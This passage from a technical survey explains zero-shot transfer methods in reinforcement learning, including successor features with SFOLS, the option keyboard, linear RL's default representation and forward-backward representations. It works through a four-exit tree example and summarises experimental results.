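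In a 10 × 10 grid with several kinds of item, the method needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1 across 500 random reward functions. Two simpler ways of choosing practice tasks, rewarding a single feature at a time and drawing weights at random, needed seven and nine. The theory doesn't guarantee this advantage on average, because the method was designed for the worst-case reward. However, adding policies after the worst case can no longer improve may still help a lot on other tasks.

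### Covering every weighted sum

A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every allowed set of reward weights. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the weights express how much a user cares about goals such as speed and safety. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, show that transfer with successor features is the same problem if each feature is treated as an objective. They also prove that GPI over such a set is optimal for every new task with allowed weights, without further training.

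Their method, SFOLS, finds the set by checking the tasks where the best stored policy changes. Suppose every task in the tree mixes the old rewards, with weight $1-x$, and a reward of 9 at B, with weight $x$. From S, the old policy is worth $4.86(1-x)$ and the policy for B is worth $7.29x$. These lines cross at $x = 0.4$, where both policies are worth 2.916. Such a crossing is called a corner, and an earlier theorem shows that the library's largest shortfall always occurs at a corner. At this corner, the reward is 3.6 at B and C and 2.4 at A, so no policy can do better than these two. One of the two is therefore optimal for each mix. The task with B's reward at 9 and the others unchanged corresponds to $x = 0.5$, because halving all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best.

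The true optimum at a corner isn't known in advance, so SFOLS uses an upper limit. The best value for a mix of two tasks can't exceed the same mix of their best values, here 0.6 × 4.86 + 0.4 × 7.29 = 5.83. The possible gain is this limit minus 2.916, the value the existing policies achieve at this corner. SFOLS trains on the corner with the largest possible gain, adds the resulting policy if it is new, and computes the new corners. In this example, it has to train once more to establish that there is nothing to gain. Nemecek and Parr had earlier used an equivalent limit to decide whether a new task needed its own policy, but they picked their training tasks at random.

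In one test, a submarine collected one of ten treasures while losing a point on every step. Each treasure was the best choice for some balance between treasure and time. After three rounds of training, GPI was optimal for every balance. An agent that picked one stored policy per task needed 13 rounds to match it. GPI can therefore be optimal without a complete coverage set, although the guarantee of optimality assumes one.

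Alegre and colleagues also compared SFOLS with the worst-case method. In a grid with four rooms and three classes of object, the worst-case method did better for the first five policies but then stopped improving, while SFOLS kept improving. With a robot arm and four targets, SFOLS solved the problem with five policies, and the other methods had not matched it after three times as many. In a final test where the task changed at random every 10,000 steps, the SFOLS library always performed about as well as the alternatives or better, without learning anything new.

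The guarantee holds only if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Rescaling the rewards can't turn a penalty into a reward, so this restriction does lose some generality, although Alegre and colleagues say it doesn't because the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. To cover a task with a reward of −20 at A, the designer would need to add a feature that is −1 at A. Adding features can greatly increase training time, because the number of corners generally grows exponentially with the number of features and each corner may require another policy. Training a single policy took 100,000 steps for the submarine and a million for the four rooms.

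More structured features can let a small library of policies achieve many goals. With the features described earlier, Grimm and colleagues learn one policy for reaching each interval, or $km$ policies for $k$ aspects of a scene with $m$ intervals each. They prove that GPI can then achieve at least $(m+1)^k$ goals, where the extra 1 counts the option of ignoring an aspect. For three aspects with five intervals each, 15 policies are enough to achieve at least 216 goals. This works only if the agent can control each aspect without disturbing the others.

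### Changing the weights along the way

GPI uses the same weights in every state. The option keyboard, first proposed in 2019, lets them vary. A second policy, called the meta-policy $\omega$, looks at the current state and the task and outputs a weight vector, and the agent uses it in place of $w$:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top \omega(s,w)$$

In the tree, the meta-policy can correct the wrong turn with only the old policy in the library. The prediction for going left includes visits to A, so at S the meta-policy can make the agent go left by putting all the weight on A. At L it puts all the weight on B, and the agent earns 7.29. One stored policy is enough to produce every route through this tree.

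The meta-policy still has to learn that going left is worthwhile because of what lies beyond L, which the old policy's predictions omit. The option keyboard therefore reduces the number of stored policies by moving some of the planning into the meta-policy. Learning $\omega$ may be easier than learning a policy from scratch, since the same weights often work for many steps in a row. But the agent can respond to a new task immediately only if it has already trained $\omega$ on a suitable range of tasks.

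*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents Option Keyboard Basis, a method for choosing which policies to store. It starts with one policy and trains the meta-policy on tasks at the corners. It then checks whether some action would earn more than the one the keyboard chooses. If so, and if the meta-policy is fully trained, the keyboard can't express the best behaviour with its current library. The method adds a policy for the task with the largest average shortfall, removes any policy that has become redundant, and trains the meta-policy again.

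They prove that the final library is never larger than a convex coverage set and that the keyboard is optimal for every allowed weighted sum of the features. The proof assumes that each new policy is optimal and that training finds the best meta-policy whenever the keyboard can express it, but neural networks don't guarantee either condition. In the experiments, they also limited each stage of meta-policy training to five rounds and estimated the shortfalls from sampled experience.

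In a task where a cart mined two ores and tried to save fuel, the keyboard came close to optimal performance with two or three base policies. It also did better than SFOLS in a driving task. In a third test, a robot arm moved a block, and the reward depended on the block's distance from two, four, six or eight target positions. The keyboard's advantage over SFOLS grew with the number of targets. The comparison did not favour the keyboard, which had the same number of steps per round as SFOLS but had to spend half of them on the meta-policy. As the number of targets grew, a version that picked its training tasks at random came closer to the full method, so careful selection mattered less. All the base policies shared one network that took the task weights as an input, which used less memory than a separate network for each.

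The option keyboard can also handle some rewards that aren't weighted sums of the features. In a grid with two types of item, the agent had to collect all the items of one type before any of the other. Alegre and colleagues kept the stored policies and trained a new meta-policy for this task. The agent solved it, while a DQN agent trained from scratch failed. The meta-policy needed practice on the new reward, so this was faster learning rather than zero-shot transfer.

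Even if the weights can be chosen freely in each state, the keyboard can't select some actions. Suppose three actions have predicted totals of 0, 1 and 2 for a single feature. A positive weight selects the action with 2, and a negative weight selects the action with 0. No weight selects the action with 1, even if a new reward makes it the best.

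## Computing from a fixed default policy

Generalised policy improvement finds exit B only if some stored policy would take it from L. Linear reinforcement learning doesn't need a library of policies. The agent stores one set of predictions, made under a fixed default policy such as choosing at random, and uses them to compute near-optimal values for any new exit rewards. However, it solves a slightly different problem, in which departing from the default policy incurs a penalty.

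### A cost for departing from the default

*Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced a class of decision problems in which the agent directly adjusts the probabilities of the next state and incurs a penalty for each adjustment. For example, a rocket falls under gravity by default and burns fuel to do anything else. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) presented a model of planning in the brain based on this idea. The model uses the penalty mainly to turn an ordinary decision problem into one that is easier to solve.

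Assume for now that each action $a$ leads to one certain next state, $s_a$. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy $\pi$ and the default policy $\pi_d$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_d(a\mid s)}$$

The penalty is zero when the agent's policy matches the default and grows as they diverge. If the default picks each of two actions half the time, the penalty is 0.37 for choosing one of them 90% of the time and $\log 2$, or 0.69, for always choosing it. The penalty for an action the default never takes is infinite, so the agent can't take it.

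In each state the agent receives $r(s) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d)$, where $\lambda$ weights the KL penalty. Rewards are undiscounted, and every episode ends in a terminal state such as an exit.

### From a maximum to a linear equation

The Bellman equation for this problem still contains a maximum, but over probabilities instead of single actions:

$$v^*(s) = r(s) + \max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,v^*(s_a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d)\Big\}$$

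This maximum has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each default probability by the exponential of the value it leads to, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_d(a\mid s)\,e^{v^*(s_a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_d(a'\mid s)\,e^{v^*(s_{a'})/\lambda}}$$

Substituting this policy back in removes the maximum:

$$v^*(s) = r(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi_d(a\mid s)\, e^{v^*(s_a)/\lambda}$$

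The last term is a log-average-exponential. Exponentials grow so fast that the largest value dominates the average, so the result is close to the maximum. With $n$ equally likely actions, it is below the maximum by at most $\lambda\log n$.

Taking the exponential of both sides leaves an equation in which the unknowns, $e^{v^*/\lambda}$, appear only in weighted sums. The agent can therefore solve for all states at once. With $\lambda = 1$,

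$$\exp(v^*) = M P \exp(r), \qquad M = \big(\mathrm{diag}(\exp(-r_N)) - T\big)^{-1}$$

Here $v^*$ lists the values of the non-terminal states, $r$ lists the rewards at the terminal states, and $r_N$ lists the rewards at the non-terminal states. $P$ contains the default policy's probabilities of stepping from each non-terminal state to each terminal one, and $T$ contains its probabilities of stepping between non-terminal states. For any other $\lambda$, the agent first divides all rewards and values by $\lambda$.

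The matrix $M$, called the default representation, closely resembles the successor representation of the default policy. If every non-terminal state has the same small cost, that cost acts like a discount factor, with 0.105 per step corresponding to $\gamma = 0.9$. But the successor representation gives the value of continuing to follow its policy, whereas $M$ gives the value of the best policy once the cost of departing from the default is included. $M$ doesn't depend on the terminal rewards, so when they change, the agent only has to repeat the multiplication instead of running multiple rounds of policy iteration.

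### The four-exit tree again

Take a uniform default, $\lambda = 1$, no discounting and no cost inside the tree. The row of $MP$ for S then contains 0.25 for each exit, the row for L contains 0.5 for A and B, and the row for R contains 0.5 for C and D. With B at 9, the value of L is

$$\log\big(0.5\,e^{4} + 0.5\,e^{9}\big) \approx 8.31$$

The same calculation for R, with rewards of 6 and 0, gives 5.31. The agent goes left with probability $e^{8.31}/(e^{8.31}+e^{5.31})$, or about 0.95. The table adds three other sets of rewards.

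| Rewards | Value of L | Value of R | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rewards (B = 0) | 3.33 | 5.31 | 0.121 |
| B = 9 | 8.31 | 5.31 | 0.953 |
| B = 9, A = −20 | 8.31 | 5.31 | 0.952 |
| B = 9, three more exits at L with no reward | 7.40 | 5.31 | 0.890 |

The successor representation of a random policy fails in the last two cases. In linear reinforcement learning, a penalty at A hardly matters, because $e^{-20}$ is almost zero and the agent can avoid A by departing only a little from the default policy. The three empty exits matter slightly more, because picking one exit out of five departs further from the default than picking one out of two.

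When B is worth 9 and A is worth 4, the agent's randomised policy earns 8.83 per trip on average. It would earn 9 if it always took the action leading to the higher value.

### How far the default can be from the best policy

$M$ still depends on the default policy, just as any successor prediction depends on the policy it is made for. It stays useful because a default policy that gives every action a nonzero probability also gives every route some probability, and a large exponentiated reward can outweigh a small probability.

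A strongly biased default can still send the agent the wrong way at S. Suppose the default takes A on 99% of its visits to L and remains uniform elsewhere. With B at 9, the value of L is only 4.91, and the agent goes left on 40% of trips. It would prefer left if the default took B on more than about 1.8% of visits to L.

Piray and Daw simulated this bias in an environment of four rooms. They let the default policy drift towards the agent's own choices over 1,000 episodes with one goal, then moved the goal. The agent did better with the trained default than with a uniform one when the new goal was in the same room, but worse when it was in a different room, because it tended to enter the old room first.

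The values also depend on the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$, with B at 9 and A at 4, the values of L and R are 6.81 and 3.44, and the agent goes left on only 58% of trips. If A's reward then falls to −20, the value of L drops to 2.60 and going right looks better. As $\lambda$ grows, the log-average-exponential approaches a plain average, so the agent's values approach those of the random policy and lead to the same errors. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the values approach those of the original problem. Todorov used this limit to approximate shortest-path problems to arbitrary precision.

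### Simulated trees and changed goals

To test the approximation, Piray and Daw generated 100 seven-level decision trees in which each state had two branches and a random cost between 0 and 10. The agent had to find the path to the bottom with the lowest total cost. For comparison, other planners searched one to six levels exactly and used the average cost of everything below. The one-level planner makes the same choices as an agent with the successor representation of a random policy. Linear reinforcement learning with a uniform default policy came close to the lowest possible cost on average.

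The scale of the costs helped, because two costs drawn uniformly from that range differ by 3.3 on average, while the penalty for departing from the default is at most 0.69 per choice. The test also provides little evidence about transfer, because costs inside the tree are part of $M$, so each new tree needed a new matrix.

In the policy revaluation simulation, the agent did reuse a stored map. When a large reward appeared at an exit it had learned to avoid, the agent reversed its first choice without changing $M$, whether the default policy was uniform or came from the training phase. A successor representation learned in training fails this test, as Russek and colleagues found in simulations. But Piray and Daw note that the successor representation of a random policy would pass, so the model's advantage over that representation appears only in the seven-level trees.

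### Which rewards can change

In the four-exit tree, only the rewards at the exits change. Changing a reward inside the tree would be harder, because $M$ depends on the rewards of all non-terminal states. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the default representation supports transfer only for changes in terminal rewards. Successor features also allow transfer when non-terminal rewards change.

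An agent that knows what has changed can sometimes repair $M$ cheaply. If a reward or transition changes at one non-terminal state $j$, only row $j$ of the matrix inside the inverse changes. Let $d$ be the change in that row and $m_j$ the $j$-th column of the old $M$. Then

$$M_{\text{new}} = M - \frac{m_j\,(d\,M)}{1 + d\,m_j}$$

With 10,000 states, this takes on the order of 100 million operations, compared with a trillion for inverting the matrix again. Piray and Daw used the same kind of update to account for a new wall and to turn an ordinary location into a goal. In a 10 × 10 maze with 20 blocked cells, they computed the map once and then found the shortest path between every pair of locations. The saving disappears if rewards change in a large share of the states, since each of those states needs its own correction.

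Tasks with several goals are also awkward, because reaching a terminal state ends the episode. The delivery robot could treat the archive as terminal, but a round of five deliveries would have to be split into five episodes, and the method would not choose the best order for them.

### Learning the map from experience

Tse and colleagues derived two ways to build the default representation without inverting a matrix. One sweeps repeatedly through a known model, and they prove that it converges if every non-terminal reward is negative. The other learns from individual moves made under the default policy. After a move from a non-terminal state $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates the entry for every state $j$:

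$$M(s,j) \leftarrow M(s,j) + \eta\,\big[\,e^{r(s)/\lambda}\big(\mathbf{1}(s=j) + M(s',j)\big) - M(s,j)\,\big]$$

This update is nearly the same as the one for the successor representation, with $e^{r(s)/\lambda}$ in place of the discount factor. A state with a large negative reward therefore weakens the connection between the states before and after it. If the agent collects data under a policy other than the default, it has to reweight the moves to correct for the difference.

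The agent still needs $P$, the probabilities of stepping into each exit. To avoid learning $P$ separately, Tse and colleagues introduced default features, which are to the default representation what successor features are to the successor representation. They write the exponential of each terminal reward as a weighted sum of features, $e^{r(s)/\lambda} = \phi(s)^\top w$, and learn how those features spread backwards from the exits:

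$$\zeta(s) \leftarrow \zeta(s) + \eta\,\big[\,e^{r(s)/\lambda}\,\zeta(s') - \zeta(s)\,\big]$$

where $\zeta(s') = \phi(s')$ if $s'$ is terminal. The exponential of the optimal value is then $\zeta(s)^\top w$. A version with separate entries for each action gives the agent its new policy directly, with no model of the dynamics.

The test of this version used a four-room grid with four goals. Each step gave a reward of -1, or -20 in certain cells, and the goal rewards were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 50. The agent learned its default features from 100,000 random steps. The comparison agents used successor features with generalised policy improvement over a library of one, two, four or eight policies, each learned for a randomly drawn set of goal rewards. Each policy took 100,000 steps to learn and its successor features took another 100,000, so the largest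 library needed 16 times as much experience as the default features. Over 50 runs, default features worked extremely well on new goal rewards, while the performance of successor features depended on which policies were in the library.

Default features had an advantage because only terminal rewards changed, and Tse and colleagues caution that the result does not count against successor features in other settings. Random practice tasks are also an inefficient way to build a library. If each of the four goals were equally likely to be the best in a task, eight random tasks would cover all four only 62% of the time. Both methods received features that could represent the rewards perfectly. The default-feature agent always took its highest-valued action, which reduced the bias towards random behaviour.

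*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) stores the product $MP$ directly, with a row for each non-terminal state and a column for each terminal state. This is equivalent to default features with a separate feature for every terminal state. For a building with 10,000 locations and ten possible destinations, the matrix has about 100,000 entries instead of 100 million. In a 10-run repeat of the same transfer test, this method matched default features and beat every version of successor features. The agent has to know in advance which states could be goals.

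### Outcomes the agent cannot choose

The derivation assumed that the agent can pick its next state. When actions have uncertain results, Piray and Daw first solve the problem as if the agent had full control, which gives a desired probability for each next state. They then choose the action probabilities that come closest, in squared error, to producing those next-state probabilities. This works in a task where each action leads to its usual destination 70% of the time, because the action most likely to reach the better state is still the right one.

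The method fails when the agent can't control the outcomes of its actions. In their counterexample, one action leads to a state where every choice gives +10 or −10 with equal chance. The true value of that state is 0, but at $\lambda = 1$ the method values it at 9.31, as if the agent could choose the +10. The agent therefore prefers this gamble to an alternative with a higher expected reward. Tse and colleagues' action-based version has the same problem, because its formula also averages exponentials over outcomes the agent can't choose.

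### Very large and very small exponentials

Double-precision numbers overflow above about $e^{709}$ and round to zero below about $e^{-745}$. At $\lambda = 1$, the exponential of a reward of 800 therefore overflows, and the weight of a path through 40 cells with a reward of −20 each rounds to zero. Increasing $\lambda$ brings these values back into range but strengthens the bias towards the default policy. Piray and Daw raised it from 1 to 10 in one replanning simulation with large rewards. Tse and colleagues chose 1.3 and also used a slower high-precision library when they analysed the matrix.

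Neural networks make small errors that can be larger than such tiny numbers, or even turn them negative. *DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) therefore trained a network to output the logarithm of the principal eigenvector of the default representation. This eigenvector gives each state a single number that reflects how close it is to the goal, including costs along the way. In four grid worlds, the result closely matched the exact answer, even when the network's input was an image. Tse and Machado used it to speed up learning on one fixed task. Transfer to new goals would require the network to learn a separate column of the default representation for each possible goal, which they did not attempt.

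## Learning one representation for a whole family of policies

The default representation needs no library of policies, but it supports transfer only when terminal rewards change. Another way to avoid a library is to train one neural network that takes a task vector $z$ as an extra input and outputs the successor predictions of the policy meant for that $z$. When the reward changes, the agent finds the matching $z$ and gets predictions for the policy it is about to follow rather than one it followed in the past. In the four-exit tree, the prediction for going left should be 0.81 visits to A when $z$ encodes the old rewards, and 0.81 visits to B when $z$ encodes a reward of 9 at B.

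### Universal successor features

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, labelled each policy with the reward weights for which it is optimal. Their network $\psi(s,a,z)$ predicts the discounted features that the agent will meet if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The value of this policy under any reward weights $w$ is $\psi(s,a,z)^\top w$. The vector $z$ specifies the policy and $w$ specifies the reward, and the two can differ. An older kind of network, the universal value function, takes $w$ but not $z$ and outputs the value of the best policy for $w$, so it can't evaluate one task's policy on another task.

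To train the network, the agent takes a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, picks a $z$, and shifts $\psi(s,a,z)$ towards

$$\phi(s) + \gamma\,\psi(s',a',z), \qquad a' = \arg\max_b \psi(s',b,z)^\top z$$

This target doesn't contain $w$, so the agent can use the same move to train predictions for any number of values of $z$, including values whose policies it has never followed. The training tasks only determine how the agent acts while collecting data.

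For a new task $w$, the agent can set $z = w$ and follow the resulting policy. It can also apply GPI to any set of task vectors, such as those it trained on. As before, the bound on the loss grows with the distance from $w$ to the nearest vector in the set and with the prediction errors. Borsa and colleagues point out that setting $z = w$ reduces the distance to zero but relies on predictions for a policy that the network may never have trained on.

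Their first example has the same structure as the wrong turn in the tree. A traveller in a new city can go straight to the best café or the best restaurant, or take a small penalty to look around and then choose from a longer list that includes five places serving both coffee and food. The agent trains on two tasks, one rewarding only coffee and the other only food. Neither optimal policy would use the longer list, so an agent using GPI over the two never looks around. If the traveller wants both equally, that agent earns about 0.71, while the best mixed place gives a reward of 1, minus the penalty for looking around. A universal network trained on the same two tasks, but with $z$ drawn at random from the whole range of tastes, quickly came close to the best return on about 50 new tastes.

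The second test used a three-dimensional room with four kinds of object. The agents trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind, and then tried tasks with new mixtures of rewards and penalties without further learning. Universal successor features did considerably better than universal value functions. When the training values of $z$ stayed close to the four training tasks, GPI over those tasks worked better than using the new weights directly, and adding the new weights to GPI's set sometimes made performance worse. When $z$ varied more widely during training, using the new weights directly did almost as well as GPI, although that comparison had only three runs. The network's predictions for a new policy were therefore reliable only if training had covered similar policies.

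### The successor measure and its two factors

Universal successor features still need a designer or a separate learning method to supply $\phi$, and they are limited to rewards that are weighted sums of $\phi$. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need for a separate $\phi$ by predicting future states themselves. Their forward-backward representation (FB) starts from the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous spaces. An agent in a continuous space almost never visits exactly the same point twice, so the successor measure counts discounted visits to a region $X$:

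$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t \in X \mid s_0=s, a_0=a, \pi)$$

FB approximates this measure with two learned functions, each of which outputs a vector of $d$ numbers. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go from $s$ after action $a$ if it follows $\pi_z$. The backward function $B(s')$ describes how $s'$ can be reached. An exact FB representation satisfies two conditions for every $z$:

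$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, so $F^\top B$ compares the policy's future visits with the data. If the data contain few visits to a room and the policy would spend much of its time there, $F^\top B$ is large for that room. (Touati and Ollivier let $B$ depend on the action too, which matters only if the reward does.)

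In the tree, four dimensions are enough because only the four exits carry reward. Let $B$ give each exit its own coordinate, which is $1/\rho$ at that exit and zero everywhere else. $F(s,a,z)$ then lists the discounted visits to A, B, C and D under $\pi_z$.

### Why an exact factorisation gives optimal policies

Once the agent has the reward function, it computes the task vector

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,]$$

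and then takes the action that maximises $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. To see why this is optimal, start with the value of any policy $\pi_z$ in the family under reward $r$, which is the reward summed over its future visits:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \int r(s')\,M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') = F(s,a,z)^\top \int r(s')\,B(s')\,\rho(ds') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$$

This holds for every $z$, including $z_r$, so the true action value of the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. By definition, $\pi_{z_r}$ picks the action that maximises this value. The policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own action values, so those values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is optimal.

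When exit B's reward is 9, the factors of $\rho$ cancel and the task vector in the tree is the list of exit rewards, (4, 9, 6, 0). At L, B is the better exit, so $\pi_{z_r}$ takes it. The forward vector for going left at S is then (0, 0.81, 0, 0), which gives a value of 7.29, compared with 4.86 for going right. The agent makes the correct choice at both S and L without a library or any new training.

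The middle step of the proof also connects FB to GPI. Since $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$ is the value of $\pi_z$ under the new reward, the agent can compute it for several $z$ and use the one that gives the highest value. If the representation is exact, no $z$ gives a higher value than $z_r$. Touati and Ollivier suggest this comparison as a safeguard when $z_r$ lies outside the range covered in training, but they did not need it in their experiments.

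### The training loss

The agent trains $F$ and $B$ on recorded moves without rewards. For each move from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, it draws a task vector $z$ and an unrelated state $s^+$ from the data, and picks the next action $a'$ from $\pi_z$. It then reduces

$$L(F,B) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^\top \bar B(s^+)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s)\big]$$

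The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which are treated as fixed. The squared term pulls the predicted visits to $s^+$ from the current state towards $\gamma$ times the predicted visits from the next state. Predicting no visits anywhere would minimize this term on its own, but the second term prevents that by raising the prediction for the current state $s$. If $F=B=0$, the second term still favors a larger product, so that solution does not satisfy the equation FB is trained to solve. Successor features trained together with $\phi$ have no such protection against collapse.

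With a finite number of states, it is easy to check that these are the right two terms. Write $m$ for $F^\top B$ and set the derivative of the loss with respect to $m(s,a,s^+)$ to zero. For a move with a certain outcome, the result is

$$m(s,a,s^+) = \frac{\mathbf{1}(s^+=s)}{\rho(s)} + \gamma\,\bar m(s',a',s^+)$$

This is the Bellman equation for the successor measure, divided by the data distribution. Computing the loss doesn't require checking whether $s^+$ equals $s$, which would almost never happen in a continuous space.

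An additional loss keeps $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ close to the identity matrix, so the coordinates of $B$ stay uncorrelated and on the same scale. Without this loss, the scale of $B$ would be arbitrary, because doubling $F$ and halving $B$ changes no prediction.

The agent also has to choose which task vectors $z$ to practise on. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution all have nearly the same length, so Touati and Ollivier drew a random direction and took the length from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. They then shrank long vectors before passing them to $F$. Shrinking them does little harm because doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. A designer who has some idea of future rewards can instead draw $z$ from the vectors those rewards would produce.

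### From reward samples to a task vector

If the agent has only a sample of states labelled with rewards, it estimates $z_r$ by averaging $r(s)B(s)$ over the sample. If the task is to reach a known goal $g$, it can set $z = B(g)$. To avoid a forbidden state as well, it subtracts a multiple of that state's backward vector.

The average is correct only if the labelled states follow the same distribution as the training data. Suppose exit B appears twice as often in the labelled sample as it did in training, while the other exits appear as often as before. The estimated task vector would then be (4, 18, 6, 0), as if exit B gave a reward of 18. Touati and Ollivier correct for this by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the coordinates of $B$, then using the training distribution to convert the fitted weights into a task vector.

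*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* shows that $F$ gives the successor features of a rescaled version of $B$, so FB can be understood as a successor-feature method that learns its features by learning to predict future states under a whole family of policies.

### Policy dependence during training

The predictions in FB still depend on the policy, so the method learns $F$ for many policies at once, before the new reward arrives. But $F$ defines $\pi_z$ and also has to predict where $\pi_z$ leads, so the agent has to learn both together.

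Suppose that, for $z = (4, 9, 6, 0)$, $F$ is already correct at L, where the policy takes B, but still predicts visits to A for going left at S. The next time the agent trains on the move from S to L with this $z$, the target contains 0.81 visits to B. Once $F$ reaches that target, the value of going left rises from 3.24 to 7.29, and the policy at S switches to going left. SR-Dyna made the same correction by replaying moves after the reward had changed. FB does this computation in advance, for many imagined rewards.

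Each change in $\pi_z$ also makes the predictions for earlier states out of date. Q-learning has this problem for one reward, but FB has it for every $z$ at once, in a network that shares parameters across them. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in a finite environment if $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs. This does not guarantee that training will find it, and practical values of $d$ are much smaller. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step version that learns $F$ and $B$ only for the behaviour policy, which collected the data, so the predictions no longer depend on a policy that changes as they are learned.

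In the worst case, small errors in $F^\top B$ can lead to a large loss of return. If the average error is at most $\epsilon$ from every state and action, the resulting policy's return is at most $3\epsilon\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimal return, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the task never ends, the discounted visits add up to 10, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to an error of 1% of all visits. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound allows a loss of 3 out of a maximum possible return of 10.

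### The first experiments

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. They compared it with a DQN agent that received the goal as an extra input. With enough dimensions, FB matched the goal-trained agents in all four environments. In Ms. Pacman, plain DQN failed completely until they added hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever the agent ended up. FB learned faster than this version.

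Reaching a goal is a narrow test for a method meant to handle any reward, so the experiments also included avoiding forbidden areas, going to the nearer of two goals, and passing up a small nearby reward for a larger distant one. An agent can't solve the two-goal task by adding its values for each goal. In the tree, if A and B each have a reward of 1, going left is worth 0.81 for either goal alone. The sum is 1.62, but the agent can leave only once, so the true value is 0.81. FB gives the right answer because $F$ changes with $z$ and describes a policy for both goals together.

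The agents solved these tasks, but the evidence is example paths rather than success rates over many trials, and each method had only three training runs. In Ms. Pacman, $B$ took only the player's position as input, which made learning easier but restricted the agent to rewards that depend on position.

*Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* tested FB much more broadly, comparing it with ten successor-feature methods on 13 tasks, such as reaching goals in a maze and making simulated animals walk, run or jump. Most methods trained on three stored datasets, with ten runs for each combination of task and dataset. For the movement tasks, the agents received 10,000 labelled states and could do no further training. The reference score came from TD3, a standard deep method trained separately for each task on the same data with rewards included.

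FB averaged 81% of TD3's score and reached 85% on its best of the three datasets. The second-best method, successor features built on Laplacian eigenfunctions, reached 74%. These were good results for agents trained without knowing the tasks, and they made FB a standard baseline for later work. However, all the environments were deterministic and fairly small. The FB agent also used an improved training procedure that added a loss focused on $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, the only part of $F$ that determines its actions.

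### Direct and compositional methods

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) divides zero-shot methods by what the network learns. A direct method takes a description of the reward as input and outputs optimal values. A compositional method learns something else, usually a prediction of future states or features, and combines it with the reward to get values.

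| Method | Type | How the agent handles a new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned learning | Direct | Inputs the goal state |
| Hilbert representations | Direct | Finds the direction in a learned space that best fits the reward |
| Functional reward encoding | Direct | Encodes a sample of states and rewards |
| Universal successor features | Compositional | Fits reward weights by regression |
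| FB | Compositional | Averages $r(s)B(s)$ |
| Proto successor measures | Compositional | Searches for the best set of future visits |

Goal-conditioned learning has the simplest task description, since each task is a state to reach, but it can't express a task such as avoiding one room on the way to another. Hilbert representations cover more tasks by learning a space in which the distance between two states matches the time needed to travel between them. If $h(s)$ is the position of state $s$ in this space, the agent trains a policy for every reward of the form

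$$r_z(s,s') = \big(h(s') - h(s)\big)^\top z$$

which pays for moving in the direction $z$. For the delivery robot, one direction might lead from the loading bay towards the archive. When a new reward arrives, the agent picks the $z$ whose reward function fits it best.

Functional reward encoding makes fewer assumptions about the form of the reward. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, compresses a set of states and their rewards into a vector $z$. The agent first trains this encoder on a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards generated by random neural networks. It then learns values and a policy that take $z$ as input. Its performance on a new reward depends on how similar that reward is to those in the mixture.

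In practice, the two methods differ in what the network has to generalise. Given the reward (4, 9, 6, 0) for the first time, a direct method has to produce the value 7.29 by interpolating between the values of other rewards. FB has to produce the right visits and can then calculate the value from them. Producing the visits is clearly easier in the tree, because every reward for which B is the best exit leads to the same visits from S.

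Di Ventura and colleagues also distinguish methods that train without any rewards from those that train on made-up rewards. FB belongs to the second group, even though its training data contain no rewards, because each random $z$ stands for a reward that $\pi_z$ is trained to maximise.

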